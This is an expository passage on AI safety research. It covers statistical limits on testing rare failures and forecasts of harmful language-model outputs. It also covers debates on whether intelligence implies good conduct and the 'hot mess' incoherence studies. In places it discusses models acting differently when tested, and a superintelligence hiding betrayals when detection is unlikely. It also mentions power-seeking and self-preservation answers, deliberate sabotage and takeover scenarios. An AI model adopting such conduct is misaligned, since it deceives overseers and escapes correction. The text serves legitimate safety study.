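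Events without injuries still predict deaths after adjustment, while two kinds of injury don't, probably because of what American mines have to report. They must report certain events even if nobody is hurt, including roof falls, explosions, fires and failures of hoisting equipment, which can easily kill people. Many injuries, however, come from accidents that could hardly have been fatal. The result fits the idea that small events predict disasters when they share causes, although an effect of 2 per cent per event is small. Despite his objections to Heinrich, Manuele also accepts that frequent accidents may predict severe ones when they involve a source of high energy, such as electricity or heavy vehicles.

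The study can't show that preventing a roof fall would prevent a death, because careless management could cause both. The shape of the triangle also depended on how Yorio and Moore grouped the injuries. When they instead used total working days lost or restricted, the odds of a death in the next year were 2.69 times as high at mines with more than 100 such days as at mines with none, after adjusting for hours.

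### What a clean test record shows

Sometimes there are no small failures to count, only a series of tests that all went well. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failing. The chance that all of them succeed is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a system has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean trials the bound is 3 in 10,000, so a million uses could still produce about 300 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the trials can't establish that. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean trials.

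Aircraft designers aim for a far stricter target of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours (Navaie, 2026, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*). By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running day and night would still need 34 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993) made this argument about aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also considered a method that seems to avoid the problem, in which separate teams write several versions of a program and the versions vote. Like the two engines of an aircraft, the versions would hardly ever fail together if they failed independently. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and showing that the versions fail independently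 enough would take as much testing as the method was supposed to save.

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered an observer who starts out knowing almost nothing about a system's failure rate. After t hours without a failure, this observer should give the system about an even chance of surviving another t hours. If the observer initially considers every failure rate equally likely, the chance of surviving a further s hours is t/(t + s). For a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failure, the chance of surviving another million is about 1 per cent. An observer with good reasons to expect a very low failure rate could be more confident, but most of that confidence would come from those reasons because the test adds so little.

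Engineers of critical systems do have other reasons. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that such systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion demands, and that engineers support the claim that a system meets this requirement with the kind of detailed understanding that Byrnes describes. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, because the system's behaviour comes from training and developers can't follow its internal workings in detail. They recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards that engineers can verify. Navaie adds that a general-purpose AI system can receive an effectively unlimited variety of inputs, so no finite set of tests can assure its safety.

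The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, even three million trials without a failure may be little evidence of how it behaves outside tests.

### Extreme value theory

The rule of three uses only the fact that no trial failed, while extreme value theory also uses how close each trial came to failing. For example, after a storm surge flooded the south-western Netherlands in 1953, Dutch engineers wanted some dikes to withstand a surge expected once in 10,000 years. They had less than a century of measurements, but the highest water levels on record gave them evidence about how often even higher ones would occur.

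Extreme value theory describes the largest of many independent values from the same distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, approaches a fixed form as the number of values grows, that form must belong to one of three families. The Gumbel family covers distributions such as the normal and the exponential, the Fréchet family covers heavy tails such as power laws, and the Weibull family covers distributions with a finite upper limit. The theory therefore restricts the possible curves for extrapolation, much as the theory of chemical reactions does in accelerated life testing.

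Suppose the sea reaches 3 metres above normal once in ten years and 4 metres once in a hundred. If the tail is exponential, each tenfold increase in rarity adds a metre, so the 10,000-year surge is 6 metres. If the tail follows a power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the height by 4/3, so the surge is 7.1 metres. The estimates differ by more than a metre, and engineers have only a few extreme floods to help them choose between the two distributions.

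All of this assumes that the process stays the same. Suppose ordinary gales cause nearly all the surges in the record, but a hurricane reaches the coast about once in 500 years. A century of measurements has an 82 per cent chance of containing no hurricane, in which case the fitted curve will describe only the gales. The theorem still holds for the mixture, but the record is too short to reach the part of the tail that hurricanes produce.

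### Forecasting rare failures of language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied extreme value theory to AI. A developer may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then release it to users who send billions. For each test prompt, the researchers measured the elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer shows a particular bad behaviour. A prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly pass an ordinary test, but it is far more likely to cause a failure after release than one that does so once in a billion.

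They converted each p to a score, −log(−log p), and assumed the scores have a Gumbel tail with the same straight-line form as the exponential tail in the flood example. Then −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time prompts become ten times rarer. In the invented example below, the first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts. If p is written as 10^−k, k falls by 25% at each step.

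| Rarity of the prompt | Exponent | Probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1.27 | 5.4% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.53 | 29% |

Small errors in the measurements produce much larger errors in the forecast. If chance had made the second measurement 0.2 per cent instead of 0.1, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would be 5.9 per cent instead of 2.1. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to the ten highest scores, which reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

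In the main experiment, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, all meant to elicit instructions for making it. They usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes much less computation than generating many answers and checking each. They then used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for four Claude models.

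The extreme-value forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The extreme-value forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the simpler method. The extreme-value forecasts were also within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. If their average error was calculated over the same set of forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

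Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different developer instructions. Their forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller on the questions for which a developer most needs a forecast, those where the bad answer's probability had stayed at or below 0.5 in every test. There the error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method.

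The experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, because the researchers had to measure the outcome to check the forecast. On a logarithmic plot, going from a thousand prompts to a billion is twice as far as their longest test, although they suggest that reaching billions requires only slightly more extrapolation on such a plot. They also assumed that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution, but acknowledged that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their prompts to it.

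### Later tests

Measuring a prompt's probability of producing any harmful answer, instead of one specific answer, takes many attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) shows why testing more prompts can't replace making more attempts at each. Suppose a tester tries each prompt once and 1 per cent produce harmful answers. Every prompt might produce a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time, or 1 per cent of prompts might always produce one and the rest never. The results would look the same however many prompts the tester tried. But if users tried each prompt 1,000 times, nearly all the prompts would produce a harmful answer at least once in the first case, and only 1 per cent would in the second.

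Singh and Singh prove that a similar ambiguity generally remains for any fixed number of attempts. In four sets of results on mathematics and programming problems, 16 attempts per problem left the failure rate after 1,000 attempts uncertain by factors from 1.5 to over 2,600. With 64 attempts, the uncertainty nearly vanished in one set.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate these probabilities with fewer samples. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, then corrected for the alteration. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers half the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times as likely as in the original, the original's rate is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. They could estimate rates of about this size from 500 samples. The method requires access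 to the model's internals and another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

They used these estimates to accurately predict the worst case among unseen prompts, but the test was easy. The 7,725 prompts were rewordings of 309 requests, and the researchers randomly chose 30 per cent for making the forecast and used the rest to check it. Most requests would have had rewordings in both groups, and the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. Small changes in wording could also greatly change the risk. One question about spreading xenophobic attitudes had roughly a one in a million chance of producing a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4, while the worst of its 25 rewordings had a 19 per cent chance.

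Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested Jones and colleagues' forecasting method on real users' prompts that had been marked as toxic. The outcome was whether the model's reply began with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast of the worst case was too low. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast based on 250 prompts was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude for another 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many.

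They attribute this to the same problem as with hurricanes. A rare kind of prompt may be missing from the test but present after release, in which case the fitted line describes only the common kinds. To show this, they told a model to keep a password secret and made 0.32 per cent of the prompts unusually effective attacks. A test of 44 prompts has about an 87 per cent chance of including none, while a test of 891 usually includes at least one.

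This may also explain why Jones and colleagues had better results. They generated all the prompts for a given substance in the same way, so their tests were less likely to miss an entire kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the method tends to forecast slightly too high when the tail is straight, which fits the finding that only 34 per cent of the earlier forecasts were too low. Missing a kind of prompt biases the forecast low, and there is no general limit on how large that error can be.

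Better statistics can't predict failures on rare prompts if the common prompts contain no information about them. Schwarzer and Niekum instead retrained the models so that their worst scores would follow the fitted line. In the password experiment, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The retraining needs large sets of prompts that include the rare kinds, so it can make a danger predictable only if the developer already knows about it or happens to have sampled it.

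## Intelligence and good conduct in humans

Some people expect a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more intelligent than any human in nearly every field, to behave well simply because of its intelligence. The philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, discusses an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, so perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong with Nazism, and a superintelligence would likewise see what was wrong with killing everyone. The example is weaker than it looks, because Einstein and many of the others were Jewish and had to leave Germany whatever they thought of its politics. But the argument doesn't depend on it. Spelled out, it has four premises:

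1. More intelligent people behave better.
2. Their intelligence is what makes them behave better.
3. Whatever connects intelligence to conduct in people would also be present in an AI.
4. The connection would hold at levels of intelligence far above any human's.

There is good evidence for the first premise and much less for the other three.

### Intelligence and crime

*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz et al., 2015) compared Finnish men's intelligence-test scores with nine official measures of offending. According to *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, a commentary on the study, the data covered more than 20,000 men, nearly all those born in 1987, and their offences between the ages of 15 and 21. Men with higher scores offended less on every measure. The relationship was close to a straight line, with some signs of a curve at the very lowest scores and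 at the very highest, where any projection to superhuman intelligence would have to start.

*Research Review*, a survey of work on antisocial behaviour, reports that delinquents score an average of 8 IQ points below other young people. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve with the usual standard deviation of 15, a randomly chosen delinquent has about a 35 per cent chance of outscoring a randomly chosen non-delinquent. The gap was 17 points for delinquents whose behaviour problems began in childhood and persisted, but 1 point for those who offended only as teenagers. If intelligence improved conduct by helping people understand right and wrong, it is hard to see why it would make so little difference to offending confined to the teenage years.

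Crime records also include only the offenders whom the police catch. Suppose one man in ten commits a crime at every level of intelligence, but the police catch 40 per cent of the less intelligent offenders and only 20 per cent of the more intelligent ones. The conviction rates would be 4 and 2 per cent, so the more intelligent men would seem half as likely to commit crimes, though they are equally likely. Skill at avoiding detection probably doesn't explain the whole correlation, but it is the least reassuring explanation to extend to a superintelligence, which could be better at hiding misconduct without being less inclined to it.

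Researchers have often assumed that intelligence reduces crime, because the correlation remains after adjusting for childhood social position, ethnicity and parents' characteristics. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) warn that these adjustments may leave considerable confounding because social differences are very hard to measure.

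Research on family income shows that a correlation can remain after careful adjustment without being causal. *No causal associations between childhood family income and subsequent psychiatric disorders*, a study of over 650,000 Finns, found that each extra $15,000 of family income at age 15 went with a 23 per cent lower risk of arrest for a violent crime. After the researchers adjusted for many family characteristics, the reductions for the outcomes they studied, including psychiatric disorders, were only 4 to 8 per cent. When they compared siblings who had grown up with different family incomes, the reductions were 1 per cent or less. Richer families apparently differed from poorer ones in ways that the adjustments had only partly captured. This doesn't show that the effect of intelligence would disappear too.

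Heredity could also be a confounder if some genes affect both ability and conduct. In data on more than a million Swedish men, the sons of fathers with criminal records had lower cognitive ability than other sons. The researchers attributed this to shared genes rather than any direct effect of the father's behaviour, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Sons’ Intelligence Linked to Fathers’ Criminal History*.

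Schooling is more likely to be a mediator. As Frisell and colleagues note, a common explanation is that children of low ability struggle at school, which leads to behaviour problems and later to crime. If so, intelligence does reduce crime, but only in people who go to school. An AI could be extremely intelligent without gaining this benefit, so the argument's third premise could be false even if its second is true.

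### Intelligence and cooperation

Experiments on cooperation avoid some of these problems because researchers can observe every choice. Most use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Garett Jones, 2008) combined experiments with repeated versions of the game at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 per cent more often for every 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test. However, universities with higher scores also tend to have richer students, and comparing universities can't show which individuals cooperated more.

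In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave 792 students in Britain an intelligence test and had them return two days later to play several repeated games. In most prisoner's dilemma sessions, the researchers grouped the players by a trait such as intelligence without telling them. Players earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. After each round, the game continued with a probability of 0.75, and when it ended, everyone got a new partner.

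Suppose the partner cooperates until betrayed and then defects for the rest of the game. A game lasts four rounds on average, so a player who always cooperates can expect 4 × 48 = 192 points. A player who always defects gets 50 points in the first round, two more than by cooperating, but only 25 in each later round, for an expected total of 50 + 3 × 25 = 125.

Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high-scoring group cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time and the low-scoring group about 40 per cent. Much of the gap arose because lower-scoring players were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated, giving up the long-term gain for two extra points. The groups showed no comparable difference in two other games, where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain. Intelligence therefore seems to have helped players stick to a profitable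 plan, which has more to do with consistency than with kindness.

Other results support this reading. When Proto and colleagues asked the players whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, high and low scorers gave similar answers. High scorers also punished defectors at least as readily. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, did make people about 10 per cent more cooperative from the first round, but this difference faded as the game went on.

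In another version, the game continued with a probability of only 0.5. Cooperating with the partner described above still earned more than defecting, 96 points against 75, but cooperating with a stranger was riskier. If every stranger either is that kind of partner or always defects, cooperating is worthwhile when at least 38 per cent are the cooperative kind, compared with 16 per cent in the longer game. Cooperation was low in both groups, though it rose in one high-scoring session. Proto and colleagues conclude that more intelligent people are "not unconditional cooperators".

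The evidence is mixed for games in which neither player expects to meet the other again. *Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game* reports that more intelligent players cooperated less, but Proto and colleagues cite an experiment in which more intelligent people sent more money to a stranger who was free to keep it all.

When Proto and colleagues mixed high and low scorers, the high scorers didn't exploit the others, and the two groups' earnings converged. But those players didn't know their partners' scores, whereas a superintelligence would know that it was more intelligent than the humans it dealt with. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that players cooperated less when they were told about each other's intelligence. More intelligent players trusted their partners less when they knew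 those partners were less intelligent. In a game where the players had to agree on one of two outcomes and each preferred a different one, the more intelligent players tried to force their own preference when the stakes were fairly equal.

### An agent that nobody can punish

In these experiments, cooperation pays because a betrayed partner stops cooperating. Suppose an agent always defects and earns g points each time, and its partner notices each betrayal with probability q and then defects for the rest of the game. In the longer game, the agent's expected total is

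(g + 75q)/(0.25 + 0.75q).

With the original payoff of g = 50, defecting earns 125 points if the partner always notices and 200 if it never does. Cooperating earns 192, so defecting earns more only if the chance of detection is below about 3 per cent. If a successful betrayal earned 100 points instead of 50, defecting would earn more whenever the chance was below 75 per cent.

Greater intelligence could change both numbers by helping the agent hide its betrayals and gain more from each one. It could also weaken the punishment of losing a partner, which cuts a player's score from 48 points a round to 25. An agent that could earn 48 alone would lose nothing when its partner withdrew, so it would gain from defecting even if it were always detected.

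The same calculation can favour cooperation if people can still detect bad behaviour and shut the AI down, or if the AI needs something only people can supply. Intelligence might then help it recognise that cooperating is in its interest. But these conditions depend on the balance of power between the AI and people, which a large increase in the AI's capability is likely to shift. The argument's fourth premise is therefore the hardest to defend using the evidence from games.

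### What an AI would lack

Money, schooling, upbringing, fear of punishment and ordinary human emotions may all contribute to the link between intelligence and good conduct. An AI would lack most of these, although its training might replace some of them.

| Influence on people's conduct | Would an AI have it? | Could training replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Income, and a job to lose | No | Only if the AI came to value something that people could take away |
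| Success at school | No | Perhaps, since developers can reward good behaviour directly |
| Upbringing by parents | No | Partly, for the same reason |
| Genes that affect both ability and conduct | No | Developers could train for ability and conduct together, but could also train for ability alone |
| The chance of getting caught | Yes, while people can monitor and stop it | Training might produce good behaviour when nobody is watching, but this is hard to verify |
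| Empathy, guilt and shame | Not automatically | Training can reward behaviour that looks caring, but may not produce a motive to care |

Emotions such as empathy and guilt may matter most, because nearly everyone in the human data has them. A study can't show what intelligence does without these emotions unless it includes people who have very little of them. The closest cases are people with psychopathy, a condition marked by shallow emotions and a lack of remorse. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* reports that measures of psychopathy and intelligence are generally only weakly related. If intelligence were enough to produce a conscience, psychopathy should be much rarer among intelligent people.

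Whether intelligence makes people with psychopathic traits less dangerous is unclear. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* describes conflicting results on reoffending. Some studies find that young offenders with both high IQs and strong psychopathic traits are more likely to reoffend than those with only one of these. Others find that a higher IQ simply goes with less reoffending, that the relationship is curved, or that there is no relationship.

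The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about AI in a passage that *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* quotes. Members of an intelligent social species might care about loyalty, fairness and reputation, but an artificial mind needn't care about any of them. Current AI models learn from human writing and so pick up human ways of talking about right and wrong. That makes them less alien than the minds Bostrom imagined, but a model can learn to describe guilt accurately without having anything that restrains its behaviour as guilt restrains people's.

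### The orthogonality thesis

In the same 2012 work, Bostrom introduced the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal, such as money for most people, is a means to something else. Intelligence here means the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. In the standard example, a superintelligent AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips learns all of moral philosophy and uses it only to predict how people will try to stop it.

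The researcher Stuart Armstrong's version excludes goals too complex for the agent to handle and goals that refer to its own intelligence. An agent that wants above all to be stupid, for example, would make itself less intelligent if it could.

The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible, so a correlation between intelligence and good conduct in humans, or even in AI systems, doesn't refute it. The thesis also doesn't show that bad goals are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people defend the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible, then write as if they had proved a much stronger one. This criticism seems fair. The thesis undermines any guarantee that a superintelligence would be good, but estimating the danger also requires knowing which goals developers' methods tend to produce.

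Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, which they think requires general intelligence. Its second is the orthogonality thesis, which they think holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue given goals. Humans can also ask whether their goals are reasonable or morally defensible, so a system with general intelligence should be able to do the same. If the premises use different meanings of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow, and if they use the same meaning, at least one premise is false. Müller and Cannon still accept that badly designed or misused instrumental AI could cause very serious damage.

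Dung replies that a superintelligence could be fully able to evaluate its goals and still have no reason to change them. Someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to switch sides, because that would make their team less likely to win. Similarly, an AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips would usually expect to make fewer if it adopted a different goal. It could know exactly what morality requires and still keep its goal. If Dung is right, both premises can refer to the same general intelligence, and Müller and Cannon's objection fails.

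His reply is convincing for an agent with one fixed goal, but people have many vague, conflicting goals, usually including some wish to be decent. Thinking harder can change how they balance these goals. This may be part of why intelligent people behave better, since intelligence helps someone who already wants to be good work out how. An AI that learned from human writing might have a similar mixture of goals. Reflection could then change its conduct considerably, for better or worse depending on which goals it started with.

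Moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral facts, have another reply. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including true moral beliefs, and that believing an act is wrong is a strong motive not to do it. It concludes that a superintelligence would probably be moral. The idea goes back to Socrates, who thought that nobody knowingly does wrong.

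The step from belief to motive is the most controversial. Many philosophers think a person can sincerely judge an act to be wrong and feel no motive to avoid it. The essay includes a weaker version, in which moral beliefs provide some motivation that other motives can outweigh, but acknowledges that this wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. Dung rejects the stronger version too.

Even if realism and the link to motivation are both correct, an intelligent AI could still threaten human survival. A commenter on the essay points out that an AI could become intelligent enough to overpower humanity long before it became intelligent enough to discover moral truth. The truth it discovered might also be bad for us. Dung notes that the argument leaves open whether a superintelligence would wipe out humanity because that was the morally best thing to do, although he adds that people arguably shouldn't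 resist in that case.

### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Many people infer good conduct from intelligence without having read this literature. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered experiments with a total of 3,895 people. In one, 695 British participants read that experts rated an AI called OmegaAI, or a man called Tom, as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. Those who read about high intelligence expected more morality than those who read about low intelligence, and this difference in description accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in their morality ratings.

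Those participants might have meant only that an intelligent AI would understand moral rules. Myers and Everett therefore asked later participants to think of intelligence purely as the ability to achieve goals, and measured moral competence (understanding and explaining moral norms) separately from moral motivation (concern for fairness, helping others and avoiding harm). In an experiment with 353 people, the described level of intelligence accounted for about 50 per cent of the variation in ratings of competence and 16 per cent in ratings of motivation, after allowing for whether the description was about Tom or OmegaAI.

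In another experiment, 362 people rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough that raised intelligence from very low to superhuman. Ratings of moral motivation rose by about 1.07 standard deviations for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. Trust in OmegaAI rose almost as much as its moral motivation rating, while trust in Tom hardly changed.

These descriptions contained very little information, so a halo effect, in which one good quality improves people's opinion of the others, could explain much of the result. It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent machine to understand moral rules better, but a greater ability to achieve goals doesn't imply kinder goals, and participants expected those too. Their agreement is weak support for the argument that a superintelligence would be good, because they reached a similar conclusion about a machine they knew almost nothing about.

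Myers and Everett asked 365 people directly how a large increase in intelligence would change OmegaAI. Participants expected it to become both more trustworthy and more dangerous, with a larger increase in trustworthiness (0.78 standard deviations) than in danger (0.46). Myers and Everett worry that people who infer good motives from intelligence will keep trusting more intelligent models even if developers cut back on the safety training that makes current models behave well.

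## Intelligence and coherent behaviour

Greater intelligence could make an AI less dangerous by making its behaviour less coherent, even if its goals were no kinder. The hypothetical paperclip maximiser is frightening because it consistently pursues a single goal. People are far more intelligent than other animals, yet they abandon plans, hold conflicting goals and undermine their own efforts. If more intelligent agents generally behave less coherently, a superhuman AI with a bad goal might not pursue it consistently enough to overpower humanity.

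The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed this in a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. He argued that fears of a misaligned superintelligence assume "supercoherence", meaning behaviour much more coherent than that of any human or institution. Without supercoherence, he expected AI failures to resemble industrial accidents more than a takeover.

### The 2023 survey

To test the theory, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 scientists he knew, with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them each drew up a list for one category: AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people or human institutions. One of these four and four others then ranked all 60 entries by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein shuffled the list for each rater and didn't reveal his hypothesis.

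He asked the first group to judge capability, regardless of how effectively the entity used it. He asked the second group how well the entity's behaviour fitted a single fixed utility function (a formula that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them), how well it matched a self-consistent set of goals, and how little the entity undermined itself.

On average, entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence. The correlation was negative within each category of living creatures, human organisations and AI models. AI models seemed far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

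The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, and Sohl-Dickstein suspected that they had interpreted the question in different ways. He described the survey as a pilot. The question combined simplicity with not working against oneself, which are separate ideas. A thermostat fits a single goal almost perfectly because it does only one thing. A hospital that treats patients, trains doctors and runs a laboratory fits a single goal badly, but it isn't necessarily working against itself. Raters who were thinking of simplicity would have ranked intelligent entities as less coherent just because they do more things. Sohl-Dickstein also considered whether crows are as coherent as sea anemones, and people understand fewer of a crow's actions.

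For organisations, the correlation could be a selection effect. Suppose that half of all organisations are intelligent and half are coherent, that the two traits are unrelated, and that an organisation needs at least one of them to become well known. Among well-known organisations, all the unintelligent ones are coherent, but only half of the intelligent ones are. The correlation between the traits is therefore −0.5 in this group, although it is zero among organisations in general. This explanation is less plausible for sea anemones, because their inclusion in the list didn't depend on achievement.

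The entities also became intelligent through different processes. Evolution keeps an increase in intelligence only if it helps animals survive and reproduce, which Sohl-Dickstein thought might explain why living creatures seemed more coherent than AI models. AI models get their abilities from training, and developers have reason to discard models that can't finish a task. A trend from sea anemones to humans is therefore weak evidence about how coherence changes from one AI model to the next.

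### Splitting error into two parts

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced these opinions with measurements. Sohl-Dickstein, by then at the AI company Anthropic, was one of the team. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. If all of a player's darts land in one spot to the left of the bullseye, the error is all bias. If they scatter evenly around the bullseye, it is all variance. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from scatter:

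error-incoherence = variance/error.

Incoherence is 0 if every attempt goes wrong in the same way and 1 if the errors are entirely inconsistent. Textbooks usually define bias and variance across many models trained on different data. Hägele and colleagues kept the model fixed, so the variance came from random sampling as the model generated text and, for multiple-choice questions, from changes to the examples in the prompt.

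The experiments used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks were science questions from the GPQA benchmark, general-knowledge questions from MMLU, 500 programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about an AI's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being switched off. Each model made at least 30 attempts at each question or problem.

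The programming problems show what the ratio measures. A unit test is an automatic check that a program does one thing correctly. Hägele and colleagues scored each unit test as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, with 1 as the target. If a model's code passes a test in a fraction p of attempts, the error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). The error-incoherence for that test is then

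p(1 − p)/(1 − p) = p,

which is simply the pass rate. A model that passes 90 per cent of the time has an error-incoherence of 90 per cent, even if it makes exactly the same mistake in every failed attempt. A model that deliberately sabotaged one attempt in a hundred, always in the same way, would score 99 per cent. On this measure, a rare failure counts as inconsistent because the model usually does something else.

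### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues found their clearest result when they grouped questions by the length of a model's reasoning, the working it writes out before answering. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. It was also higher on programming problems where the model took more actions.

This result wasn't inevitable, although a commenter on a later critique thought it was obvious because harder tasks produce more mistakes. Mistakes can be consistent, and for a single unit test, more failures mean lower error-incoherence. For a group of tests, error-incoherence is roughly the average pass rate, weighted by each test's number of failures. A higher value on long problems therefore means that a larger share of the failures came from tests the model sometimes passed.

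Difficulty could still confound comparisons between different questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. For each question, they split the attempts at the median reasoning length. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer attempts.

Models' errors were less consistent when they reasoned for longer, but when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. One possible explanation is that confusion makes a model both reason for longer and give more scattered answers, which would account for much of the correlation. The correlation doesn't show that giving future models more time to think would make their errors less consistent.

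Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected in almost every attempt. Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the dataset. They also removed the answer options from questions about an AI's own attitudes, such as this one, and used another model to turn each free answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. These free answers generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. This result covers only variance, because bias is hard to define without an agreed right answer.

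### Larger models

The hot mess theory is about intelligence, though, and the results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on MMLU questions, grouped by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, they also had lower error-incoherence, meaning their remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence rose with model size, although the trend was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar rise in error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't.

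Hägele and colleagues also trained much smaller models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. Larger models got closer to that point, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. They inferred that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique that appeared soon afterwards, objects that the smaller models missed the lowest point because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were pursuing a different goal. This seems right, since a student who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will give the same wrong answer every time without having a hidden aim. Bias includes errors caused by ignorance as well as by misalignment, so a fall in bias may only mean that larger models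 know more.

Another claim in the critique is that coherence stayed the same or increased with size in most of the experiments. In his reply, Sohl-Dickstein pointed out that greater intelligence was clearly linked to greater error-incoherence in two of the three main settings, the 2023 survey and the bowl experiment. But the third setting, where results were mixed, was the only one that measured ordinary language models.

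Hägele and colleagues describe the effect of scale as "experiment dependent" and call the relationship inconsistent in their revised blog post. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the original post, which he said the team had written hastily. Another team member agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The team also replaced "incoherence" with "error-incoherence" in much of the paper, because coherence can mean other things, such as making few errors or consistent errors within a single attempt.

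### How much harm remains

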